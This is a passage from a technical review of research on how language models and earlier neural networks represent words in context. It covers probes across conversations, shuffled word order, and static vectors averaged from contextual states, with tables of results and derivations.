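| Nature articles | 70 million | .71 | .58 |
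| Transport articles | 50 million | .10 | .71 |
| Random part of Wikipedia | 60 million | .09 | .44 |
| All of Wikipedia | 2 billion | .15 | .64 |
| Web pages (GloVe) | 42 billion | .21 | .51 |
| Wikipedia and books (BERT) | 3 billion | .42 | .67 |

Iordan and colleagues found that a model trained on 70 million words of nature articles predicted the judgments about animals far better than one trained on 42 billion words of general text. For vehicles, the model trained on transport articles beat BERT by only .05. Predictions got worse when they mixed the nature and transport articles.

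Part of this result may be ambiguity again. *Bear* is also a verb, and a vector trained on all of Wikipedia covers both uses, while nature articles probably seldom use the verb. Iordan and colleagues found a trend towards more dictionary meanings for animal words than vehicle words, and suggest that this may partly explain why models generally did better on vehicles. The study also used only 20 objects. Each appears in nine of its group's 45 pairs, so one badly placed animal affects a fifth of the animal pairs.

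The context in this experiment is the whole training corpus, and each corpus produces its own fixed vectors. Speech to children is also a restricted domain, which may be why Huebner and Willits's networks placed body parts next to clothing. Testing the effect of context after training requires giving the same model the same word in different contexts.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, did this with about 1,000 words and 23 language models. They put each word into a neutral template, "Thinking of the following concept", and into five others that directed attention to, for example, its category or its sensory properties. The displacement of word $w$ in context $\tau$ is

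$$\phi(w, \tau) = r(w, \tau) - r(w, \tau_0)$$

where $r$ is the word's vector and $\tau_0$ is the neutral template. If every word had the same displacement, the distances between words would stay the same, and so would any categories based on them. Context can regroup words only to the extent that it moves them differently.

Hu and colleagues emphasise that each concept moves in its own direction and by its own amount, but their figures also imply a large common shift. The angle between a word's displacement and the average direction was typically about 38 to 50 degrees, whereas unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart. Roughly 40% to 60% of a displacement's squared length therefore lies along the average direction.

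The remaining variation was partly predictable. Concrete words deviated less from the common direction than abstract ones, with rank correlations of −.21 to −.41, and words with many close neighbours moved shorter distances. The pattern of displacements in one model also predicted those of new words in other models better than chance. However, Hu and colleagues compared models with each other, so their results don't show how often a word within a single model moves far enough to change category.

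### New relations set by a prompt

A long prompt can give familiar words relations they never had in the training text. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed unrelated words such as *apple*, *bird* and *sand* at random on a grid. They then gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B a long random walk over the grid, in which each word was followed by one of its neighbours. The model received only this sequence, with no description of the grid.

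Each word's vector was the average of its vectors wherever it occurred in the last 50 words of the walk. After enough context, the two main directions of these averages reproduced the grid. In another test, with words arranged in a ring, *apple* and *orange* were close together in layer 6, but around layer 26 they were almost opposite each other, matching their positions in the ring. The model also learned to continue the walk, and in a later reproduction it gave about 90% of its probability to valid neighbours after about 1,000 words.

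The days of the week gave a different result. The model already represents them as a circle in their usual order. When Park and colleagues used a prompt that linked them in a new order, the old circle still occupied the two strongest directions, and the new one appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, the model eventually predicted the next day well according to the new order.

Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations to reflect meanings set by the prompt, and that this lets it perform the task. A 2026 reply, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, offers a simpler explanation. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that copy information between positions, add information about the previous word to the current word's vector. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so each word's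 average vector includes information about its neighbours.

Six words in a ring show why this is enough to produce the geometry. Give each word a vector $e_i$ of length 1, at right angles to all the others, and add the average of its two neighbours:

$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \tfrac{1}{2}(e_{i-1} + e_{i+1})$$

The cosine between adjacent words rises from 0 to .67. For words two steps apart it is .17, and for opposite words it is still 0. The similarities now show the ring, although the words themselves have not changed. This is the effect that Tony Plate pointed out to Elman, but here attention produces it instead of recurrence.

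The reply also tested the explanation in Llama by switching off attention heads, of which the model has 1,024:

| Heads switched off | Probability on valid next words | Grid in the averages |
|---|---|---|
| None | about .90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about .85 | not reported |
| Top 32 that find what followed the word before | about .40 | preserved |
| Top 32 that copy the previous word | about .30 | disrupted |

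The second row from the bottom is the most informative because the grid remained even though the model had become much worse at the task. The geometry is therefore not enough for good predictions. It may still contribute, since Park and colleagues found in a preliminary test that changing the vectors along these directions affected the predictions. The reply acknowledges that the simple mixing account doesn't explain why the grid only becomes clear after many words, even though the heads that copy the previous word are active from the start.

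If the model had really given the words new meanings, it should be able to use those meanings for something else. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, with four models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. The models usually continued a walk correctly when the answer immediately followed the walk. They struggled when a few formatting tokens came in between, even though their vectors reflected the grid about equally well.

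In a harder test, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it. On the 4-by-4 grid, the models got about 40% of new words right. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues found that the grid was less visible in the words' vectors during the examples than during the walk. This may be because much of the grid came from neighbouring words, and the examples put different words next to each other.

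The next tests included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of 2025 that reason in writing before they answer. Some of the models tested did fairly well when the words formed a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Newer models may do better, and a model that reasons in writing can work out the grid without storing it in the geometry of its vectors.

### Answers that change sides during a conversation

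Random walks are an unusual kind of text. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for similar changes in dialogue. The category they studied, whether an answer is factual, applies to statements rather than nouns, but the measurement problem is the same.

They asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions and supplied both answers in turn. A trained probe then learned to distinguish factual from non-factual answers from the model's state at "Yes" or "No". To summarise how well it did in a new context, they added up the difference between its scores for the two answers:

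$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^-$ is the non-factual one. A negative margin means the probe tends to score the non-factual answers as more factual.

A short prompt declaring it "opposite day" made the margin negative for basic science questions. But the probe might have learned which answer the model was expected to give, which in ordinary conversation is also the factual one. Jayabahu (2026) points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that when two labels agree on every training example, those examples cannot show which label a probe reads. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the factual and expected answers often differed.

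They then gave the model two prewritten conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one it discussed its own consciousness, and in the other it made claims about chakras and finally called itself a god. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, but for questions about the topic of the conversation it became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
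|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The figures are the share of answers that were factually correct. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth as the model switched sides. Science-fiction stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model had a role. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was playing a role and that its knowledge had not changed. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and small in the 4-billion-parameter one.

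They used few conversations. They also measured the state after supplying the answer, so they could not easily test whether the state caused the model's behaviour. Still, the results show that a trained probe can work well on short questions and give the reverse answer later in the same conversation.

### Whether the word moves or the direction turns

When a trained probe assigns a word to a new category, the word's state may have crossed a boundary that stayed in place. Alternatively, the model may now encode the whole category along a different direction, so that the old probe no longer measures it. Suppose a classifier trained on ordinary sentences stops labelling *apple* as a fruit after a conversation about computers. Other fruits and some tools, none of them mentioned in the conversation, can serve as controls:

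| What changed | Old classifier on the control words | *Apple*, after retraining on the control words in the new context |
|---|---|---|
| *Apple* moved | still correct | still not a fruit |
| The direction turned | often wrong | a fruit again |

The general questions in Lampinen and colleagues' study are controls of this kind. The probe still classified the answers to them correctly after the conversations about consciousness and chakras, so the direction had not changed for factual answers in general, and the answers about the topic had moved along it. The first opposite-day result is harder to interpret because the classifications for the general questions flipped too. This could mean that the direction had reversed or that the probe had been detecting the expected answer all along.

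Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the direction itself. For each of several thousand statements, they subtracted the model's state before a false response from its state before a true one, once with a relevant passage in the prompt and once without. The angle between the two differences is

$$\theta = \arccos \frac{v_{\text{c}} \cdot v_{\text{nc}}}{\lVert v_{\text{c}} \rVert \, \lVert v_{\text{nc}} \rVert}$$

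where $v_{\text{c}}$ is the difference with the passage and $v_{\text{nc}}$ the difference without it. In all four models, the two were nearly at right angles in the early layers and closest in the middle or somewhat later. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it.

This suggests the direction does turn, but the angle probably overstates how much. Adarsh and colleagues calculated an angle for each statement and averaged them. If both differences contain the same truth direction, each plus an unrelated part of equal length, the angle is 60 degrees even though the shared direction has not turned. Averaging the differences over many statements before measuring the angle would remove most of this effect.

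In an SRN, the output matrix $W_y$ is fixed after training, so a given hidden state produces the same predictions in every context. If *june* has a month-like state after one set of words and a name-like state after another, its state has moved relative to the fixed directions that the output layer uses. A trained probe can still fail in a new context, because its directions come from the experimenter's examples and may not be the ones the network uses. The controls are essential in the middle layers of a transformer, because later layers can treat the same vector differently depending on the surrounding text.

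## What the order of the context words contributes

The words around *june* can show whether it is a month or a name. Some, such as *july* or *calendar*, would do so in any order, but others help only in the right place. For example, *in* suggests a month when it comes right before *june*, but very little when it appears elsewhere in the sentence. In Huebner and Willits's experiment, the networks scored 5 points higher with ordered context than with shuffled context. Grammar may not account for the whole difference, because shuffling also removes other information.

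Turning *she fed the dog* into *the she fed dog* removes a syntactic relation, but it also gives the noun a different neighbour and makes the input unfamiliar. Other manipulations separate these losses, at least in part:

| Manipulation | Syntactic relations | Nearness to the target word | Resemblance to the training input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the whole context at test | lost | lost | lost |
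| Shuffle only distant words at test | partly lost | kept for the nearest words | partly lost |
| Train and test on shuffled text | lost | lost | kept |
| Learn from close neighbours, ignoring their order | lost | kept | kept |
| Swap the nouns in *the dog chased the cat* | changed | mostly kept | kept |

### Shuffling at test in recurrent networks

*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* measured how close context words must be to a predicted word for their order to matter. The researchers trained LSTMs on news or Wikipedia text and gave them 300 tokens of context before each word they had to predict. They shuffled a stretch of 20 tokens at different distances from that word. This made predictions much worse when the stretch came directly before the word, but had a negligible effect when it was 20 or more tokens away. When they shuffled all the context beyond a given distance, the effect disappeared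 once that distance reached about 50 tokens.

The LSTM still used words further away than that, but it treated them much like an unordered list of content words. Replacing the distant words with random text from the training set made predictions worse, while shuffling them did not. In another test, removing the content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) 5 or more tokens back raised perplexity by about 65%, compared with 17% for removing the same number of random words. Beyond 20 tokens, only content words had a sizeable influence.

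The networks had never trained on shuffled text, and unfamiliar input could only have added to the loss, so the measured losses are upper bounds on what order contributes. The result for distant words is more secure because shuffling them caused no loss. The losses within 20 tokens are harder to interpret, and all six context words in Huebner and Willits's test fall within that range.

*Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* examined single units rather than predictions. The researchers took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* and split each at a comma followed by *and*. An LSTM processed the second part of each sentence after its original first part and after 30 other passages. A unit's activation usually differed between these versions at first, and the difference faded over the shared words. The unit's *timescale* is the number of words over which this difference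 halved. About 70% of the 635 units had timescales under 3 words, and about 13% had timescales over 7. When a full stop separated the two parts, most timescales were close to zero, so the LSTM largely discarded the previous sentence.

When the context words were shuffled instead of replaced, most units had similar timescales, but some units, nearly all of them ones with long timescales under replacement, had shorter timescales. The study concludes that most units depend on which words are present, and that the others can retain context only if it is coherent.

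The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a unit unaffected by word order would also have a shorter timescale after shuffling. For example, a unit that counts food words has the same value after *we ate the cake* as after *cake the ate we*, so shuffling produces no lasting difference. Replacing the phrase with *he sold the horse* produces a difference that lasts as long as the unit retains the count. The first conclusion has a similar weakness. If a unit responds only to the last word or two, shuffling changes those words just as replacement does, and both differences fade equally fast. Comparing a unit's activation after two shuffles of the same words would be a more direct test, because a unit unaffected by order should respond identically to both.

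### Training on the altered context

O'Connor and Andreas, who trained a new transformer on each kind of altered context, gave each model 512 altered tokens followed by normal text. They expressed the damage as a share of what the extra context was worth:

$$A = \frac{L_{\text{altered}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{full}}$ is the loss with the extra context intact, $L_{\text{none}}$ the loss without it, and $L_{\text{altered}}$ the loss with the altered version. A value of 0 means the change removed none of the information the model could use, and 1 means it removed all of it. The mid-range figures are for the first 256 tokens after the altered context, and the long-range figures are for the next 256.

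| Change to the earlier context | Lost, mid-range | Lost, long-range |
|---|---|---|
| All words shuffled | 41% | 84% |
| Groups of three words shuffled | 31% | 50% |
| Words shuffled within groups of three | 14% | 41% |
| Whole sentences shuffled | 17% | 14% |
| Earlier text from the same document instead | 55% | 69% |

Shuffling within groups of three words can turn *man bites dog* into *dog bites man*, yet it removed only 14% of the mid-range information. So most of the information the models used remained when each word stayed close to its original place. Even deleting everything except the nouns removed only 20% of it.

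The long-range figure of 84% seems to contradict the LSTM results, where order beyond 50 tokens made no difference. Part of the explanation may be that the 84% is a share of a small gain, as extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%. Transformers can also copy information directly from distant words, while an LSTM has to carry it forward in its state.

O'Connor and Andreas also tested a model trained only on normal context. Deleting words by part of speech did considerable damage to this model but little to models trained with such deletions, so much of the damage must have come from the unfamiliar input. Small, local shuffles did fairly little harm whether or not the model had been trained on them, so the penalty for unfamiliarity depends on the manipulation. These results therefore can't be used to estimate the penalty for the SRNs, which received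 no intact context at all in the shuffled test.

### Training on shuffled sentences

A model can learn a lot from text without normal word order. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained RoBERTa, a version of BERT, on books and Wikipedia with the words of each sentence shuffled. They then trained it further on normally ordered examples of several language tasks. Its accuracy was on average 3.3 points lower than that of a model trained on normal text, while the accuracy of a model trained on words drawn at random according to their frequency was 18 points lower.

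The average hides large differences between tests:

| Training text | Recognising paraphrases | Tense of the main verb | Detecting swapped neighbours | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.5% | 87.8% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Groups of up to four words shuffled | 94.3% | 88.3% | 76.1% | 66.9% |
| Single words shuffled | 89.7% | 87.9% | 58.4% | 59.0% |
| Random words | 58.6% | 68.5% | 57.4% | 65.4% |

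Training on shuffled text did not hurt performance on tense, which a trained probe can usually identify from word forms such as *walked*. Detecting that two adjacent words have been swapped requires information about order, and on that task the model trained on shuffled text did hardly better than the one trained on random words.

The paraphrase test should also require knowledge of word order, because many of its sentence pairs contain the same words but differ in meaning. But the model could learn about order from the unshuffled examples in its further training. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled those examples too, accuracy fell noticeably. The agreement test involved no further training and only compared the probabilities the model gave to the correct and incorrect forms of a verb. Accuracy on this test was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

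In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022), Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues replied that the shuffled text had kept some of its order. RoBERTa splits rare words into pieces, and Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before they were split. The pieces of a word therefore stayed together in the right order, which was enough to teach the model that neighbouring positions are related.

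Some pairs of words also stay together by chance. If $n$ words are put in random order, the probability that a given word is still directly followed by the same neighbour is

$$\frac{(n-1)!}{n!} = \frac{1}{n}$$

After shuffling, a 25-word sentence keeps about 4% of its neighbouring pairs and a 5-word sentence about 20%. The rule that no word could stay in its original place changes these figures slightly. Shuffling therefore changes short sentences less, which matters for speech to children, where utterances are often about four words long. Ravishankar and colleagues found that sentence length provides a further clue, since some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

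Their direct test of the models is less convincing. A simple classifier identified which of two words came first in a sentence with about 81% accuracy for the normal model, 65% to 72% for the shuffled-text model and about 50% for a model without any information about positions. But the classifier used vectors for normal sentences, and the first two models receive each word's position as part of their input. The classifier may only have recovered that input, which would not show that the model had learned anything about English word order.

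Ravishankar and colleagues also found tasks where training on shuffled text did more harm. One is choosing the noun that a pronoun refers to, as in *Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him*. On a large set of such problems, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 55.7%. Another task, the closest of these to the problem of *june*, is deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. There the score fell from 67.4% to 63.0%, while the model without positions scored 55.4%. The drop from training on shuffled text was therefore just over a third of the drop without positions.

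Whether these models represent grammar depends heavily on the measure used. Sinha and colleagues trained a parser on the vectors, and it found the correct grammatical link for 69% of words with the shuffled-text model and 80% with the normal one. But it also found 74% with the model trained on random words, so the parser had evidently learned much of the grammar from its own training examples. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) used a different measure of how well grammatical structure can be recovered, and the shuffled-text model never scored above .093, compared with .815 for BERT.

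Word analogy tests have a similar problem. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) found that the models trained on shuffled text did about as well on them as the model trained on normal text. This included the model whose text was shuffled across the entire corpus, which leaves almost no information about which words belong together. The scores are therefore probably weak evidence of what the models learned from their training text, including whether they can learn relations between words without word order.

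### Unordered neighbours in speech to children

In *Child-directed speech is optimized for syntax-free semantic inference* (2021), You, Bickel and colleagues asked whether a learner needs syntax to work out that *break* and *open* involve causing something, while *look* and *want* do not. They trained skip-gram, which ignores the order of a word's neighbours, on about 3.2 million words each of speech to children, adult conversation and written text. They then compared the cosine distance between 23 causative verbs and 9 others with the average distance between random pairs of verbs.

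In speech to children, the two groups were further apart than random verbs, most clearly when the model used only one neighbour on each side. In adult conversation and writing, the distances were similar to or smaller than those between random verbs. Adding grammatical relations to the training data helped with most window sizes for the adult texts but not for speech to children, probably because adults repeat the same patterns when they talk to children. For example, of 974 uses of *open* as a verb, 77 had a pronoun on both sides.

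You et al. call the model's input "maximally syntax-free", but a window of one word still reflects which words are next to each other. Shuffling the words within each utterance before training would give each verb different neighbours and could remove the effect. The window also included markers for the start and end of each utterance, so the model could learn whether a verb tends to come first or last. The study shows that the model can do without grammatical relations and the difference between left and right, but not that it can do without word order entirely.

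Two groups of verbs can also be far apart without either being a coherent category. The non-causative verbs include very common ones such as *go*, *say* and *want*, so some of the distance could reflect word frequency. However, a separate cluster analysis grouped prototypical causatives together, which supports the interpretation in terms of meaning.

For nouns, there is stronger evidence that unordered neighbours are enough, because skip-gram did as well as the LSTMs on Huebner and Willits's categories.

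### Shuffled input in large language models

Recent models differ greatly in how well they perform on shuffled input. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave reasoning models the written solutions to problems from a mathematics competition, with all the words in random order. The models still produced the correct answer 62% to 90% of the time. They almost never did when given random words instead, and shuffling the pieces of words lowered accuracy nearly as much. These results show that a large model can use words in an unfamiliar order, but the models may not have been able to follow the argument, since the correct number may have stood out in the shuffled text.

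Other tasks give the opposite result. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) tested two older multilingual models on filling in missing words, and full scrambling brought their accuracy close to zero in every language. Lost grammatical roles can hardly explain the whole drop in Russian, which marks subjects and objects with word endings that scrambling leaves in place. Much of the drop probably occurs because scrambling separates words from their usual neighbours and produces input unlike what the models were trained on.

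Kang and He (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, asked twelve language models to restore scrambled four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The models often restored fewer than 35% of the expressions, even though four different characters have only 24 possible orders. They were consistently better at conveying the meaning, which may often have been possible without knowing the order of the characters.

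These studies measure output, whereas Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, used representational similarity analysis to compare the internal vectors of 16 models in pairs. When they altered the input to one model in each pair, paraphrasing the sentences lowered the correlation from .47 to .44, while scrambling the words lowered it to .22. Scrambling had little effect in the first layer and more in the middle layers.

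When Wu and Khosla changed *The president advised the doctor* to *The doctor advised the president*, the correlation barely moved, although the meaning changed. The new sentence is still normal English, which suggests that the large effect of scrambling came mainly from broken phrases and unfamiliar input, not from changes in who did what. That would make the scrambling result weak evidence that the vectors encode how the words of a sentence are related. Changing a negation did lower the correlation sharply, from .43 to .18, but it also replaced words, such as *nobody* with *a person*, so it is not a pure test of order.

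Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, looked for these roles more directly in four models released between 2018 and 2023. In all four, the vector for *the lawyer saved the author* was more similar to that for *the author saved the lawyer* than to that for *the author was saved by the lawyer*. People judged the reverse. Classifiers trained to detect whether two sentences had the same roles mostly scored below 60% on the hidden units (chance is 50%). One of BERT's attention heads reached 79%, so the model computed the roles, but they had little influence on its sentence vectors. A test of overall similarity could therefore miss an order-dependent distinction that the model can make.

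### Which distinctions need order

The category of a noun is the same in nearly every sentence, so a network can learn it by combining many imperfect clues. Losing the word order of one sentence doesn't matter much, because *dog* will occur near *fed*, *barked* and *tail* again. Most of the evidence for sentiment also comes from single words, and the network that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo studied lost only about 4% of its accuracy when they shuffled the words in the reviews.

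"The lawyer saved the author" and "the author saved the lawyer" contain the same words, so identifying who saved whom requires their order, and no amount of other text can settle it. The same is true of what a negation applies to and, often, of what a pronoun refers to. Order matters less consistently for word senses. *Calendar* anywhere in the sentence suggests that *june* is a month, but in a short utterance the only clue may be the word directly before it.

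Even these distinctions do not always require the original order, because the words can make one order much more likely than the others. Given *ate*, *girl*, *the*, *the* and *apple*, the girl almost certainly ate the apple. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a language model to reconstruct the order of shuffled sentences before giving them to other models. This restored most or all of the performance lost to shuffling on a standard set of language tasks. Good performance on shuffled text can therefore mean that a task does not need order or that the model can infer the order from the words.

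### What a drop in score can prove

If shuffling the words at test time lowers a network's score, its states depend on word order, but they may not encode syntax. Training the network on shuffled text makes such input familiar, but still doesn't separate the effect of grammar from the effect of how close words are to each other.

A more specific test would swap grammatical roles, such as giver and receiver, and leave the sentence normal. For the probe word *cup*, one could compare *the baby gave mummy the cup* with *mummy gave the baby the cup*. An adult might say either sentence to a child, and the word before *cup* is the same in both. If the SRN's category score stayed the same across many such pairs, these roles would not explain the 5-point benefit of ordered context. That outcome seems likely, because the two sentences are equally good clues that a cup is an object.

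A score that stays high when the context is shuffled doesn't prove that the unordered words contributed anything, because the noun keeps its own input weights whatever the order of the words around it.

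## Words shown alone and vectors averaged over contexts

Measuring what a noun contributes without its context requires a vector for the noun itself. In an SRN, it hardly matters whether this vector is the noun's input weights or the hidden state for the noun shown alone, because that state is little more than the weights passed through the squashing function. In a transformer, dozens of layers separate a word's input vector from its final state, and the two can differ greatly. Most researchers prefer a third option, averaging the word's states over many sentences.

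### Three ways to get one vector

Transformers split less common words into pieces, so each method must also say how to combine them. The usual choice is the mean. Let $E(w_j)$ be the input vector for piece $j$ of a word with $k$ pieces, and let $h(w \mid c)$ be the mean state of the pieces, at some chosen layer, when the model reads the word in text $c$. The three vectors are

$$v_w^{\text{input}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} E(w_j) \qquad v_w^{\text{alone}} = h(w \mid w) \qquad v_w^{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(w \mid c_i)$$

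where $c_1$ to $c_n$ are sampled sentences that contain the word.

| Vector | Information that enters | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights | What training stored for the word or its pieces | Split words have no vector of their own |
| Word alone | The same, plus what the layers add without any context | The input is unlike the training text |
| Average | The word, plus whatever its sampled sentences have in common | The result depends on the sample and mixes different senses |

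### Isolated and averaged words in BERT

Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, compared lone words with averages over up to 10 or 100 contexts. They used BERT models for six languages and took vectors for the 100,000 most frequent words in each. Static fastText vectors served as the baseline. These are the scores for three of their five tasks, each with the best set of layers:

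| Task | Alone | 10 contexts | 100 contexts | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a word's translation (10 language pairs) | .401 | .407 | .410 | .448 |
| Finding documents in another language (6 pairs) | .096 | .109 | .110 | .148 |
| Naming the relation between two English words | .718 | .722 | .721 | .660 |

Averaging helped slightly, and 100 contexts were hardly better than 10. The true benefit may be somewhat larger, because words that never occurred in the sampled text kept their lone-word vector in the averaged sets. The relation task is easier than its five equally common answers, such as synonym and antonym, suggest. A classifier given random vectors scored .473, when guessing would score about .2, probably by learning which words tend to appear in which relation.

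In Vulić and colleagues' translation results, vectors for words shown alone did better than vectors averaged over contexts in all four language pairs that include Russian, although the paper states that words shown alone cannot match averages. For English and Russian, the scores were .488 for words alone and about .46 with averaging. One possible cause is that the Russian sentences came from United Nations documents, which may be a poor sample of how Russians use most words. The Russian model could also be the cause, and the experiment cannot separate the two because it did not vary the source of the sentences.

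The choice of layer mattered more than the number of contexts. With 100 contexts, the correlation with human similarity ratings for English was .503 at the input layer, .513 at the first layer and .361 at the ninth, so context added only .01 to the input layer's score. Context helped more in translation between English and German, where the score rose from .310 at the input layer to .400 at the third layer, then fell to .287 at the last. Averaging several lower layers worked better than using any single one.

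BERT never receives a word entirely alone, because it places a marker before and after every input. Including these markers' vectors in a lone word's average lowered the best translation score from .401 to .356. Contexts made more difference in multilingual BERT, which covers 104 languages, raising the translation score from .217 to .277.

### Comparing averages with Word2Vec and GloVe

Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, found a larger gap between the two methods. In BERT, averaged vectors scored much higher than vectors for words shown alone, and the other transformers they tested showed the same pattern. They scored the vectors by how closely the cosine ranking of word pairs matched people's ranking. The ratings in SimLex-999 measure similarity, so *car* and *automobile* should score higher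 than *car* and *road*. SimVerb-3500 has the same kind of ratings for verbs.

The tests contain 2,005 different words, so 10,000 sampled sentences amount to about 5 per word, and a million to about 500:

| Vectors | Sentences per word | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | – | .442 | .364 |
| GloVe | – | .371 | .227 |
| BERT, 12 layers | about 5 | .457 | .304 |
| BERT, 12 layers | about 50 | .501 | .349 |
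| BERT, 12 layers | about 500 | .513 | .395 |
| BERT, 24 layers | about 500 | .524 | .428 |

BERT's averages therefore make better static vectors than methods designed for the purpose, although BERT was trained on about half as much text as GloVe. But each BERT score comes from whichever layer did best on that test. Bommasani and colleagues report that BERT still does better with one layer fixed for all tests, which is true of the 24-layer model. The 12-layer model with its first layer fixed scored .355 on SimVerb-3500, slightly below Word2Vec.

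The advantage does not extend to every transformer. On a set of 65 noun pairs, the 12-layer GPT-2 reached .516, compared with .679 for Word2Vec. The 12-layer RoBERTa's best layer was layer 0 on all four tests. If that is the input layer, as is usual, processing the sentences did not improve its vectors.

A simple calculation shows why the first few sentences help most. Suppose a word's identity accounts for a share $W$ of the variation among individual states, and the particular sentence for a share $C$. Averaging over $n$ independent sentences leaves $W$ unchanged and divides $C$ by $n$, so the word's share of the remaining variation is

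$$\frac{W}{W + C/n}$$

With values of 30% and 65%, which are within the ranges Houghton and colleagues found in transformers, the word's share is 32% for one sentence, 82% for ten and 98% for a hundred. This fits the small difference between 10 and 100 contexts. *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (2021) also found that gains from additional text level off quickly.

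It also fits Bommasani and colleagues' observation that the best layer moved deeper into the model as they averaged over more sentences. On SimLex-999, it moved from layer 1 to layer 15 of the 24-layer BERT. States in later layers vary more with context, so they need more sentences before their averages settle.

### What happens to the first word of a text

Current language models read from left to right, and their attention heads mix information from earlier positions into each word's state. When a noun is shown alone, its first token has no earlier positions, so the heads can only return information about that token. This problem is not visible in BERT's results.

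*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tested every vocabulary item at the start of a text in seven models from the Llama and Qwen families. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items produced *massive activations* there, in which a few units take values that can be thousands of times larger than usual, but the same items rarely did so later in a text. Most of the items that didn't produce them at the start were rare characters whose input vectors had stayed near their random starting values. This is also a reason for caution when using input weights for rare words.

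An early layer adds the huge values, and a late layer cancels them. Each layer in between first rescales its input to a standard length, which leaves the huge values dominant and makes everything else tiny. Suppose the states are (1000, 3, −1) for *dog* and (1000, −2, 4) for *spoon*. Their cosine is .99998, although the cosine over the last two units alone is −.71. Those two units still distinguish the words, and the difference reappears once the late layer cancels the large value. But the middle layers receive almost the same input for both nouns, so they can add little that is specific to either.

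Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced how Llama 3.1 8B detects the first position. Mixing vectors that point in different directions shortens them, and only the first token escapes this. If the vectors being mixed have length 1 and an average cosine of $\alpha^2$ with each other, then mixing them with weights $p_i$ gives an expected squared length of

$$\alpha^2 + (1 - \alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

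The first token has a single weight of 1, so the result is 1. For a token that attends equally to ten positions, with $\alpha^2 = .3$, the result is .37. In the model, the average length after the first attention layer was .87 at the first position and .59 at position 64. Later components amplify this difference, and within two blocks the first token's state points in nearly the same direction whatever the token is. Peng and colleagues call this state "semantically vacuous".

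An experimenter can partly avoid this by keeping the marker that some models place at the start of every text, which moves the noun to second position. The marker's effect varies between models. Peng and colleagues measured how often attention heads gave over 30% of their attention to the first position, a pattern called an *attention sink*. Removing the marker lowered this rate from 94% to 89% in Llama 3.1 8B, where the first ordinary word became the sink instead. In Mistral 7B, where the sink depended on the marker itself, the rate fell from 87% to 2%.

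Other studies also found both effects. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved the marker to the sixteenth position in several models, and both the marker and the new first token attracted attention. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), a model trained with the marker always in first place lost its sink when the marker was removed, as Mistral did, while models trained without a marker used whatever token came first as the sink. None of these studies measured semantic categories, so how far a category score would fall remains unknown.

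### A short prompt and a single space

There are direct measurements of how well lone words work in text-embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole input and often serve as search tools. Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, gave seven of them bare words, words with extra spaces, and words after short prompts such as "meaning:". These are some of the correlations with human ratings on SimLex-999:

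| Model | Word alone | Space before the word | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| voyage-3 | −.07 | .09 | .59 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | .29 | .50 | .57 |
| text-embedding-3-large | .57 | .49 | .65 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | .54 | .54 | .58 |

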